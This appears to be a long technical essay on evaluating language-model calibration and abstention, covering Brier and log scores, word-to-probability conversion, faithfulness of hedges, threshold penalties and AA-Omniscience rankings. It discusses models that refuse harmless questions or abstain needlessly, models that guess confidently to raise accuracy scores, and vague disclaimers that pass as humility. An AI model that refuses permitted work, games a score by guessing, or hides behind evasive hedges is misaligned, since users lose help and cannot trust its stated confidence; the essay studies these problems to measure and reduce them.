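If a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being correct, its expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest expected score only by stating p. With p = 0.6, the expected score is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%.

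Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. One example is the unsquared gap between c and y. With p = 0.6, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so the score would reward exaggeration.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It awards ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and the penalty grows without limit as c approaches 1. Band and colleagues trained a model with it but didn't use it for evaluation, because a single reader who assigned the correct answer zero probability would make the average infinite.

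The Brier score doesn't replace accuracy. A model that gave only absurd answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would get a perfect score of 0. This becomes a serious problem when developers train models on the score.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) relies mainly on AUROC, arguing that both ECE and the Brier score can reward a model for always stating its average accuracy. This can happen with the Brier score even though Model 1, which had flat confidence, did worse than Model 2, because Model 2 was perfectly calibrated and real models aren't. The paper's own system, CURE, got 84.4% of its claims right on the benchmark FactBench, with an ECE of 0.136, a Brier score of 0.195 and an AUROC of 0.667. A model with the same accuracy that stated 84.4% confidence in every claim would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.844 × 0.156 = 0.132, both better than CURE's.

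AUROC has the opposite weakness because it uses only the order of the confidences. A model that stated 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one would get a perfect AUROC of 1, even though every answer it gave at 98% confidence was wrong. A developer therefore needs to look at accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together.

### Turning words into probabilities

All these formulas need a number, but most answers express doubt in words. A judge usually converts the words to numbers using a list of phrases and the probabilities people assign to them. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey results of this kind. The table shows some of these results in percent.

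| Phrase | Median reading | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | ± 10.9 |
| We believe | 75 | ± 15.0 |
| Probably | 70 | ± 12.9 |
| About even | 50 | ± 4.9 |
| Unlikely | 20 | ± 15.0 |
| Improbable | 10 | ± 17.5 |

Suppose a model is right on 70% of the answers in which it writes "probably". A reader who takes the word to mean 70% will find the model calibrated, one who takes it to mean 83% will find it overconfident by 13 points, and one who takes it to mean 57% will find it underconfident by 13 points. An ECE that a judge computes from words therefore depends on whose interpretation of those words the judge uses.

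Such lists are also short. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) argues that a survey behind several of these judges is too narrow for ordinary conversation, since it covers 18 expressions and has responses from just over 123 people. The 2022 table has no entry for "I think", the hedge in answers C and D. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its numbers from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* replaces the single number with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The curve can be narrow for "about even" and wide for "improbable", so it reflects how much readers disagree about each expression.

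The judge's prompt also makes a large difference. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) added hedges to 300 answers and compared a judge's readings with average human ones. The correlation was 0.665 with the paper's own prompt but only 0.210 with a prompt from earlier research. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.884 on short texts with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a high correlation only means that the judge ranks phrases much as people do. A judge that read every phrase 15 points too high would correlate perfectly with people and still make every model look more confident than it sounded.

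A judge's own knowledge can also distort its readings. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked language models what probability another speaker's words expressed. Seven of the ten models gave human-like numbers, but whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers much more than people's. Suppose a judge knows the answer is 1948 and reads "probably 1948" as 80% and "probably 1953" as 55%. The model under test wrote "probably" both times, but the judge would record higher confidence for the right answer, adding discrimination between right and wrong answers that the model's wording didn't contain.

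A developer can reduce this risk by having the judge interpret the hedge and check the answer in separate calls. In the first call, the judge receives "It was probably [year]", with the year blanked out and no reference answer, and returns the probability that the wording expresses. In the second, it receives the year and the reference answer and decides whether they match.

### Calibration for a particular reader

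Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated for a given reader if its text enables that reader to make calibrated forecasts. To test this, they turned a trivia question into a request for a paragraph on the topic. They gave a reader the paragraph, then the original question, and asked for probabilities for the possible answers, telling the reader to ignore prior knowledge. The readers were language models in most tests and crowdworkers in one.

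One question was which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's apple barrel. The calibrated model's paragraph gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. A model gains nothing by adding wrong books to the list, because any probability it gives them reduces what is left for the right one. Answer H ("1947, 1948 or 1949") also lists several candidates, but it doesn't include a probability for each.

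Band and colleagues compared versions of the model Llama 2 7B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The version trained only for accuracy was right 63.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.367, which equals its error rate, as we would expect if readers gave almost every answer full confidence. The version trained for calibration was right 64.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.108. With human readers, the ECE fell from 0.404 to 0.116. A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. GPT-4 was right 78.0% of the time, but its ECE without special prompting was 0.220, again equal to its error rate and about twice that of the version trained for calibration.

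### Whether the wording matches internal confidence

Band and colleagues compared the reader's confidence with the facts. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared it with the model's internal confidence instead. For each claim, a judge estimates its decisiveness, which is the probability that someone would give the claim based only on how the answer puts it. The model then answers the same question another 20 times. Its internal confidence is 1 minus the share of those answers that contradict the claim. For an answer with n claims,

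faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model answers "1948." and gives a different year in 8 of 20 further answers. Its internal confidence is 0.6. "1948." has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is about 0.6. If the judge rated the decisiveness of "I think it was 1948, but I'm not certain" at 0.5, that answer's faithfulness would be 0.9. An answer of 1953 would get the same scores if the model repeated it as often, because faithfulness doesn't depend on which year is correct.

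To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged faithfulness at each level of internal confidence, then averaged those results with equal weight. They called this score conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges scores 0.5 because its faithfulness at each level equals its internal confidence, and the levels average 0.5.

They tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on two sets of questions. Without instructions about doubt, the models didn't hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Gemini Ultra got the best score, 0.70, when instructed to hedge if unsure, but its score fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included examples.

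A model can score above 0.5 for faithfulness even if its wording is unrelated to its confidence, although *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes 0.5 as the score of such a model. Suppose a model attached the same hedge to every answer and the judge read that hedge as 50%. Its faithfulness at internal confidence v would be 1 − |0.5 − v|, which averages 0.75. That is higher than any score in Yona and colleagues' tests, and higher than the 0.5 to 0.7 that the 2026 paper gives for current leading models. A score above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges in the right places. It is better to also check whether decisiveness rises with internal confidence. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two.

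Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 16 models and 10 datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to express doubt, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. The correlation between a model's average decisiveness and its confidence across datasets was below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models. More elaborate prompts, which asked models to reflect on their own confidence, improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

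Liu and colleagues tested three methods for improving the match between confidence and accuracy on four models, and none reliably made the models more faithful. Temperature scaling had mixed effects. The other two methods lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Some models were also more faithful on the datasets where their internal confidence was a worse guide to accuracy. So a judge can't infer calibration from faithfulness, or the reverse.

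All these scores rest on the assumption that the model uses hedges as people do. A model might instead use "perhaps" in its own consistent way, and a developer could then learn how much confidence it signals. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. It measured the average internal confidence behind each hedge on one set of questions and used that average to predict the confidence behind the same hedge on others. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. The error was larger on other datasets for all 13 models.

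The models' rankings of their hedges looked consistent partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. Without that option, the correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Liu and Cohan conclude that unhedged sentences anchored the rankings and that the order of the hedges was only weakly consistent. The small model Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, with a correlation of 0.77 before the change and 0.78 after it. A developer who wants to interpret a model's hedges would need a separate list of what each hedge means for each kind of task, and even that list would be approximate.

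Internal confidence is hard to measure too. For models that write out long chains of reasoning, Gani and colleagues estimated confidence at each step in three ways: from the model's internal activations, from the probabilities of the words it chose, and from repeated sampling. DeepSeek-R1-8B was rated more faithful than QwQ-32B under the activation and word-probability methods, but less faithful under sampling. Some of the disagreement may come from arbitrary scales. The word-probability method, for example, divides its raw value by 8 and caps it at 1, so a result of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance.

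### Asking for a number, reading the wording or sampling

| Method | Extra work per answer | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a number | Almost none | Confidence stated on request | Numbers are often high whatever the quality of the answer |
| Have a judge read the wording | One call to the judge | What a reader would understand | Depends on how the judge converts words |
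| Ask the question repeatedly | 10 to 20 more answers, and a comparison for each | Consistency | Rates an error highly if the model always repeats it |

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number avoids having to convert words into numbers, but the number may carry little information. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found stated confidence less reliable than the probabilities models assign to their own words. Liu and colleagues call the evidence on that comparison conflicting, and much of it comes from older models. Asking for a number also changes the answer, so the result may not describe what users see in ordinary conversation.

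*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* found that repeated sampling was the most robust signal it tested, but notes the extra computation this requires. With 20 samples for each of 1,000 questions, the model has to write 20,000 more answers, and a judge has to compare each one with the original.

To find out whether users are misled, the judge should read the wording, because that is what users read. Sampling several answers to each question can then help explain a bad result. Suppose a model states every answer without hedging and is right 60% of the time. If its repeated answers agree more often when they are right, the model has a usable signal of doubt that it doesn't express, and a better prompt might get the model to express it. If it repeats its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones, sampling reveals no such signal.

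### Long answers

A long answer needs a separate confidence rating for each claim. For example, an invented answer might read, "Herman Leonard photographed jazz musicians. He probably opened his studio in 1948, and it may have been on Perry Street." A single rating of 70% would understate the confidence expressed in the first claim and overstate it in the last.

The judge first has to split the passage into claims and record the confidence expressed in each. It has to do this before rewriting a claim for a search, because the rewritten version, such as "Herman Leonard opened his studio in 1948", no longer contains words like "probably". The judge then checks each claim, and a program computes ECE, the Brier score and AUROC over the claims from many answers.

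Band and colleagues did this for biographies of 500 people. Claude 2 split the text into claims, extracted any stated percentages, and converted other hedges to probabilities using a short list of phrases with agreed values. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.601 for the model trained only for accuracy and 0.266 for the one trained for calibration. The calibrated model also got a larger share of its claims right (46.8% against 39.9%). Band and colleagues attribute a similar gain at an earlier stage of its training to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. Comparisons of this kind should therefore also consider how specific each model's claims are.

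CURE states its confidence in each claim, so a judge doesn't have to infer it. Before writing the answer, it lists its claims with a confidence score for each. It then drops those below a chosen threshold and prints the score beside each claim that remains. On biographies, 65.9% of CURE's claims were correct, compared with 45.7% of the original model's, but CURE's ECE was worse, at 0.189 against 0.124. Liu and Wang say the original model was well calibrated because it gave uniformly low confidence to claims that were mostly wrong. That can't be the full explanation, because uniform confidence would have given an AUROC of 0.5, and the original model's was 0.691, slightly higher than CURE's 0.676.

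The judge's mistakes in checking claims also affect measured calibration. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on a large set of claims and is right on 90% of them, but the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in ten. The judge will then mark only 81% of the claims correct, and the calibrated model will look overconfident by nine points. This could easily happen in practice, since about a third of VeriScore's rejections were wrong in the check by Amatya and colleagues. A developer can estimate the effect by having people recheck a sample of the rejected claims.

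Claims in the same answer tend to be wrong together. If a model confuses Herman Leonard with another photographer, that one mistake may make all 30 claims in the biography wrong. A hundred biographies with 30 claims each therefore provide far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, and the margin of error should reflect how much results vary between biographies.

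## How to score "I don't know" against a wrong answer

After a judge labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, someone still has to decide how many points each label earns. Those points determine when a model scores higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know".

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is one reason models still make things up.

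In their proof, a model that abstains always scores zero. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, and a wrong answer also scores zero, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however unsure the model is. For example, a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being a stranger's birthday, so guessing on thousands of such questions can be expected to earn some points. The argument still holds for a model with a search tool, because guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

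Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten benchmarks prominent in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with faults such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a made-up answer. Language models grade the answers on four of the ten, so a wrong guess will occasionally pass as correct.

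A post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, repeated the comparison with and without an instruction to make a best guess if unsure. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's barely changed (20.6% to 20.2%). o4-mini's lead disappeared once both models guessed, so it had led because it guessed more.

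The proof shows what a model should do to maximise its accuracy, but not that this is why any particular model guesses. Accuracy scoring puts pressure on developers, but they can evidently resist it, since models that face the same benchmarks behave very differently. In tests from November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that when Claude 4.5 Haiku didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one less than 30% of the time. GPT-5 did so more than three times as often.

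### The threshold rule

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This beats the 0 points for abstaining when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, and so

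p > t

Therefore, t is a confidence threshold. A model gains by answering when its chance of being right is above t, and by abstaining when that chance is below t. The table applies this rule to a model with a 60% chance of being right about the year of Leonard's studio.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
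| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper prints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the 2026 version uses 3.

Penalties of this kind are much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues cite India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. They propose that the question state the penalty, because the penalty determines when a guess is worthwhile. They also propose that developers add penalties to the benchmarks they already use instead of building separate tests for hallucination.

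Even a small penalty can reverse a ranking. With the figures from OpenAI's post, gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes o4-mini once the penalty reaches about 0.04 points per wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 4%.

### The same rule on different scales

Published scoring schemes look more different than they are. If a right answer earns R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, answering pays when pR + (1 − p)W > A, or

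p > (A − W) / (R − W)

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that only the threshold on the right-hand side affects how models rank, provided that a right answer earns more than an abstention and an abstention earns at least as much as a wrong answer. Two schemes with the same threshold differ only in scale and starting point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use rewards of 1 − t, 0 and −t, which are the threshold rule's rewards multiplied by 1 − t.

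| Scheme | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience index | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Half credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) | t |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | t | 0 | t |
| Terven and colleagues | 1 − t | 0 | −t | t |

AA-Omniscience awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Halving these scores and adding 0.5 produces 1, 0.5 and 0, so giving half credit for abstaining is equivalent to deducting a full point for an error. Under both schemes, a model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

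The scale matters when a benchmark averages results from several thresholds. Under the 2025 scheme, a wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9, so the errors at 0.9 dominate the average. Under Terven and colleagues' scheme, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.9 points.

### A worked example

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 10 wrong and abstains on the other 45. If the scorer deducts k points for each wrong answer, A scores 60 − 40k and B scores 45 − 10k.

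| Threshold t | Cost k | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 45 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 50 | 42.5 | A |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 35 | B |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 15 | B |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −45 | B |

A leads when the threshold t is below 1/3, and B leads when it is above. A makes 45 more attempts than B and gets 15 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. The extra attempts succeed one time in three, so they are worth making only if t is below 1/3.

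A model scores below zero when the share of its attempts that are right is less than t. A got 60% of its attempts right and B got about 82% (45 of 55), so at t = 0.9 both would lose to a program that replied "I don't know" to everything and scored zero.

Kalai and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in GPT-5 in 2026. They had the model answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so the check would lower the model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy. But with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. These figures imply that the check reduced right answers by about 7 and wrong answers by about 30 in every 100 questions. It therefore raises the score at any threshold above roughly 0.19.

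### AA-Omniscience and its October 2026 version

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, fixes the threshold at 0.5. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Models answer 6,000 original questions from memory, on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. At the launch in November 2025, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero, and only slightly.

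Gemini 4 Carbon currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than these scores suggest. Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

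The benchmark gained influence in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis added it to its Intelligence Index, a widely followed overall ranking, and removed three older tests, according to The Decoder. One of the removed tests, MMLU-Pro, gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis also runs a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked developers to do with existing benchmarks. These changes make their 2025 survey partly out of date.

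### The hallucination rate and how to misread it

AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

Because the denominator leaves out every right answer, the rate is the share of a model's non-correct answers that are wrong, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. The first two models in this table are invented, and the others are A and B from the worked example.

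| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, rarely abstains | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9% | 90% |
| Knows little, often abstains | 10 | 45 | 45 | 45% | 50% |
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| B | 45 | 10 | 45 | 10% | 18% |

A reader who saw only the last column would think the first model much less reliable than the second, although it gives one fifth as many wrong answers. A model that never abstains has a rate of 100% even if it makes just one mistake.

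GPT-5.5, for example, had the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience when it came out in April 2026, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%. *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), published by the Latvian news site bb.lv, called that rate shockingly high but rightly warned that it doesn't mean most of the model's answers are false. The rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer fully correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or 37% of all questions.

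Needless abstention also lowers the hallucination rate. If the first model in the table declined 40 of the questions it now gets right, it would still give nine wrong answers, but its rate would fall from 90% to 18%. The rate does show how often a model makes a false statement when it doesn't produce the right answer, but it should appear next to accuracy and the share of all answers that are wrong.

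On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on the main score. A model with that rate needs to get about 48% of the questions right to score 46, so Argon must get fewer right. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. (These estimates come from rounded figures and assume that partial answers count as zero.) Fable and Carbon therefore differ in the same way as models A and B, and their order switches at a threshold of roughly 0.35. Carbon leads the ranking because Artificial Analysis chose 0.5, whereas Fable would be ahead of it at 0.2.

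### Who chooses the threshold

No single threshold t suits every use. A wrong answer could lose a lawyer a case, but it matters little to someone brainstorming names for a pub quiz team. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical to work out for every question and group of users. They argue that even an arbitrary t makes the test objective if the question states it, because the prompt then includes the scoring rule. If the question doesn't state t, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does may each score best at some threshold, so their ranking depends on a value missing from the prompt.

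Ravikumar proposes publishing the scores at every threshold instead of choosing one. Any sensible set of three rewards reduces to a single threshold, so a curve from t = 0 up to 1 covers all of them, and readers can look up the score at the threshold that fits how they weigh wrong answers against declined ones. The calculation needs only the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, so developers don't have to run the models again.

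Ravikumar applied the method to eight models from 2024, using their published SimpleQA results. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Rank by accuracy | Rank at t = 0.5 | Rank at t = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 7 | 4 | 1 |

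Claude 3 Sonnet comes first at t = 0.67, although it attempted only a quarter of the questions and got 23% of those right. All eight models scored below zero at both thresholds, and the two that abstained most took the top two places at t = 0.67. Ravikumar therefore includes a line for a model that always abstains. Above the threshold where a model's curve crosses that line, the model scores worse than it would by always abstaining. The crossing point for o1-preview is 0.47, the highest of the eight.

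An overall curve can hide differences between groups of users. A model might decline medical questions in Swahili far more often than in English. Under this scoring, that would be right if the model knew less in Swahili, but not if it knew just as much. Ravikumar proposes reporting each group's abstention rate together with its accuracy on the questions attempted, matched for difficulty.

There is also a direct link between the curve and the Brier score. Suppose a model states confidence c in each answer, and a program withholds the answer whenever c is below t. With rewards of 1 − t, 0 and −t, the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 − (1 − c)²)/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. Averaged over many questions, this comes to

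(accuracy − Brier score) / 2

where accuracy covers all the answers, including those the program would withhold. The two models compared earlier, which were both right 60% of the time and had Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.15, would score 0.18 and 0.225. A model that offers only absurd answers with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score but only 0 here, the same as for abstaining.

### Whether models can follow a stated threshold

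Ravikumar's curve rescores answers that a model gave without knowing the penalty, so it can't show whether the model would have abstained more if told the penalty was higher. Kalai and colleagues tested this in 2026 by adding the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The table gives the average score per question when a wrong answer lost one point.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
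|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when the question stated the scoring rule, and with one exception, they abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also helped when wrong answers carried no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess, so its accuracy without that instruction had understated what it could recall.

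But the models didn't abstain nearly enough. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They adjusted in the right direction but still overestimated their chances of being correct. These models date from 2025, and newer ones with much lower hallucination rates may do better.

Terven and colleagues found an even weaker response to the stated threshold in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. They trained it with rewards that depended on the threshold, then tested it at thresholds it hadn't seen in training. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions it answered fell by only about two percentage points. The share fell by about as much in a version trained with rewards that didn't depend on the threshold.

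Their more successful approach used a selector, trained separately from the answering model, to estimate the probability that each answer was right. A program showed the answer only if that probability exceeded t. On TriviaQA, the share of questions answered fell from about 41% to 21% between the same two thresholds. Averaged over both, the selector showed more answers than a simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%).

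The selector's estimates didn't carry over well to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. There, 43% of the answers it showed counted as wrong, and every method in the study scored below zero. A program can apply any threshold exactly, but its results depend on the quality of its probabilities, which may need recalibrating for each kind of question.

### How the judge's errors limit the threshold

High thresholds also demand a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly rejects a share e of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, an answer with probability p of being right will earn the point with probability p(1 − e). Answering then pays only when

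p(1 − e) > t

The SimpleQA grader wrongly rejected about 1.6% of right answers, so with a threshold of 0.9, a model that is certain of its answer should still give it. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted. With that judge and the same threshold, a model should abstain even when it is certain, because its chance of getting the point is at most 85%.

Faulty reference answers have the same effect. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the exam benchmark that came before MMLU-Pro. If each of those errors made a right answer look wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would fail at any threshold above about 0.935. String matching is riskier still. When Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong. They had picked the responses to cover different kinds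 of cases, so the true rate is probably different. A developer should measure the share of right answers the judge accepts before setting the threshold t, and keep t well below that share.

### When some errors cost more than others

The threshold rule penalizes every wrong answer to a question equally, however harmful or far off it is. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a lift, where a sign that overstates how many people it can carry does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student revise. In the question about Leonard's studio, "1949" and "1853" both count as incorrect, although the first is only a year out and has a respectable source.

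Different thresholds for different questions deal with part of this problem. A benchmark could state t = 0.3 for trivia and t = 0.95 for drug doses. That doesn't help when the possible errors within one question differ in cost. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of giving the right dose, an 8% chance of a harmless error that costs 1 point and a 2% chance of a dangerous one that costs 50. Its expected score is

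0.9 − 0.08 × 1 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.18

so it should abstain, even though it is 90% likely to be right. If both errors cost 1 point, the expected score would be 0.8 and it should answer. To score such a question properly, the judge has to report how serious an error is, and people would first have to agree on the costs.

Three labels also leave out most of the ways people express doubt. "I think it was 1948" has to count as either an attempt or an abstention, although it tells the user more than "I don't know" and commits the model to less than "1948". Kalai and colleagues call their three categories incomplete for this reason, but defend them as an improvement on two. In a long answer, a model can also decide whether to abstain on each claim separately, keeping the studio and leaving out the address. Ravikumar limits the proposal to questions with a single short answer, because a biography that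 omits doubtful claims is neither an attempt nor an abstention as a whole.

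## Evasive answers that look like calibrated uncertainty

Answer G, "Accounts of his early career differ, and dates from that period need care", sounds like a careful historian, and a judge that looks for humility may reward it. Many grading schemes give it the same label as answer F, "I don't know". To treat the two answers differently, a judge has to distinguish between several kinds of answers that all sound careful.

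### Eight kinds of cautious answer

The examples all respond to the question about the year Leonard opened his studio.

| Kind | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Honest abstention | F: "I don't know." | The model can't help, so look elsewhere |
| Hedged commitment | C and D: "I think it was 1948 [or 1953], but I'm not certain." | A year that needs checking |
| Coarser true answer | E: "In the late 1940s." | A range of about five years |
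| Several answers at once | H: "It was 1947, 1948 or 1949." | Three candidates |
| Blanket disclaimer | G: "Accounts of his early career differ…" | Almost nothing |
| Change of subject | "Leonard is best known for his photographs of jazz musicians." | A fact the user didn't ask for |
| Unneeded clarifying question | "Do you mean the studio he owned or one he rented?" | Nothing yet |
| Refusal on safety grounds | "I can't share details about a private person's premises." | A rule stopped the model |

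G is a blanket disclaimer because it would fit a question about almost any photographer of the 1940s. It would not be evasive if it gave specifics, as in "Leonard gave 1948 in an interview, but the Lucie Awards profile gives 1949." That answer also reports that accounts differ, but it narrows the date to two years and explains the doubt. A blanket disclaimer can also follow a real answer, as in "1948. I can make mistakes, so please check important facts." A judge should then grade the year and ignore the warning, because a warning that the model adds to every answer doesn't show how reliable this one is.

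A safety refusal needs its own label. Ravikumar distinguishes it from abstention, which should depend on the model's confidence, and leaves refusals to safety benchmarks because counting them would distort a capability score. The refusal in the table is a mistake because the question is harmless, but the developer would have to fix the model's safety training, since teaching the model to judge its own knowledge better wouldn't help.

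Benchmarks often report these kinds together. Cheng and colleagues publish a "hedging rate" for each model, the share of answers the judge labelled "not attempted". GPT-5 mini's rate was 67.6% on the questions that test recall. The label can cover evasive answers and refusals as well as expressions of doubt, and it leaves out hedged commitments such as C and D, so despite its name, the rate does not measure how often a model hedges.

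### How answers C to H should score

These scores assume that a plain right answer earns 1 point and a plain wrong answer loses 1, as in AA-Omniscience.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| C: "I think it was 1948" | 1 |
| D: "I think it was 1953" | −1 |
| E: "In the late 1940s" | 0.5 |
| F: "I don't know" | 0 |
| G: "Accounts … differ" | Below 0 |
| H: "1947, 1948 or 1949" | 0.33 |

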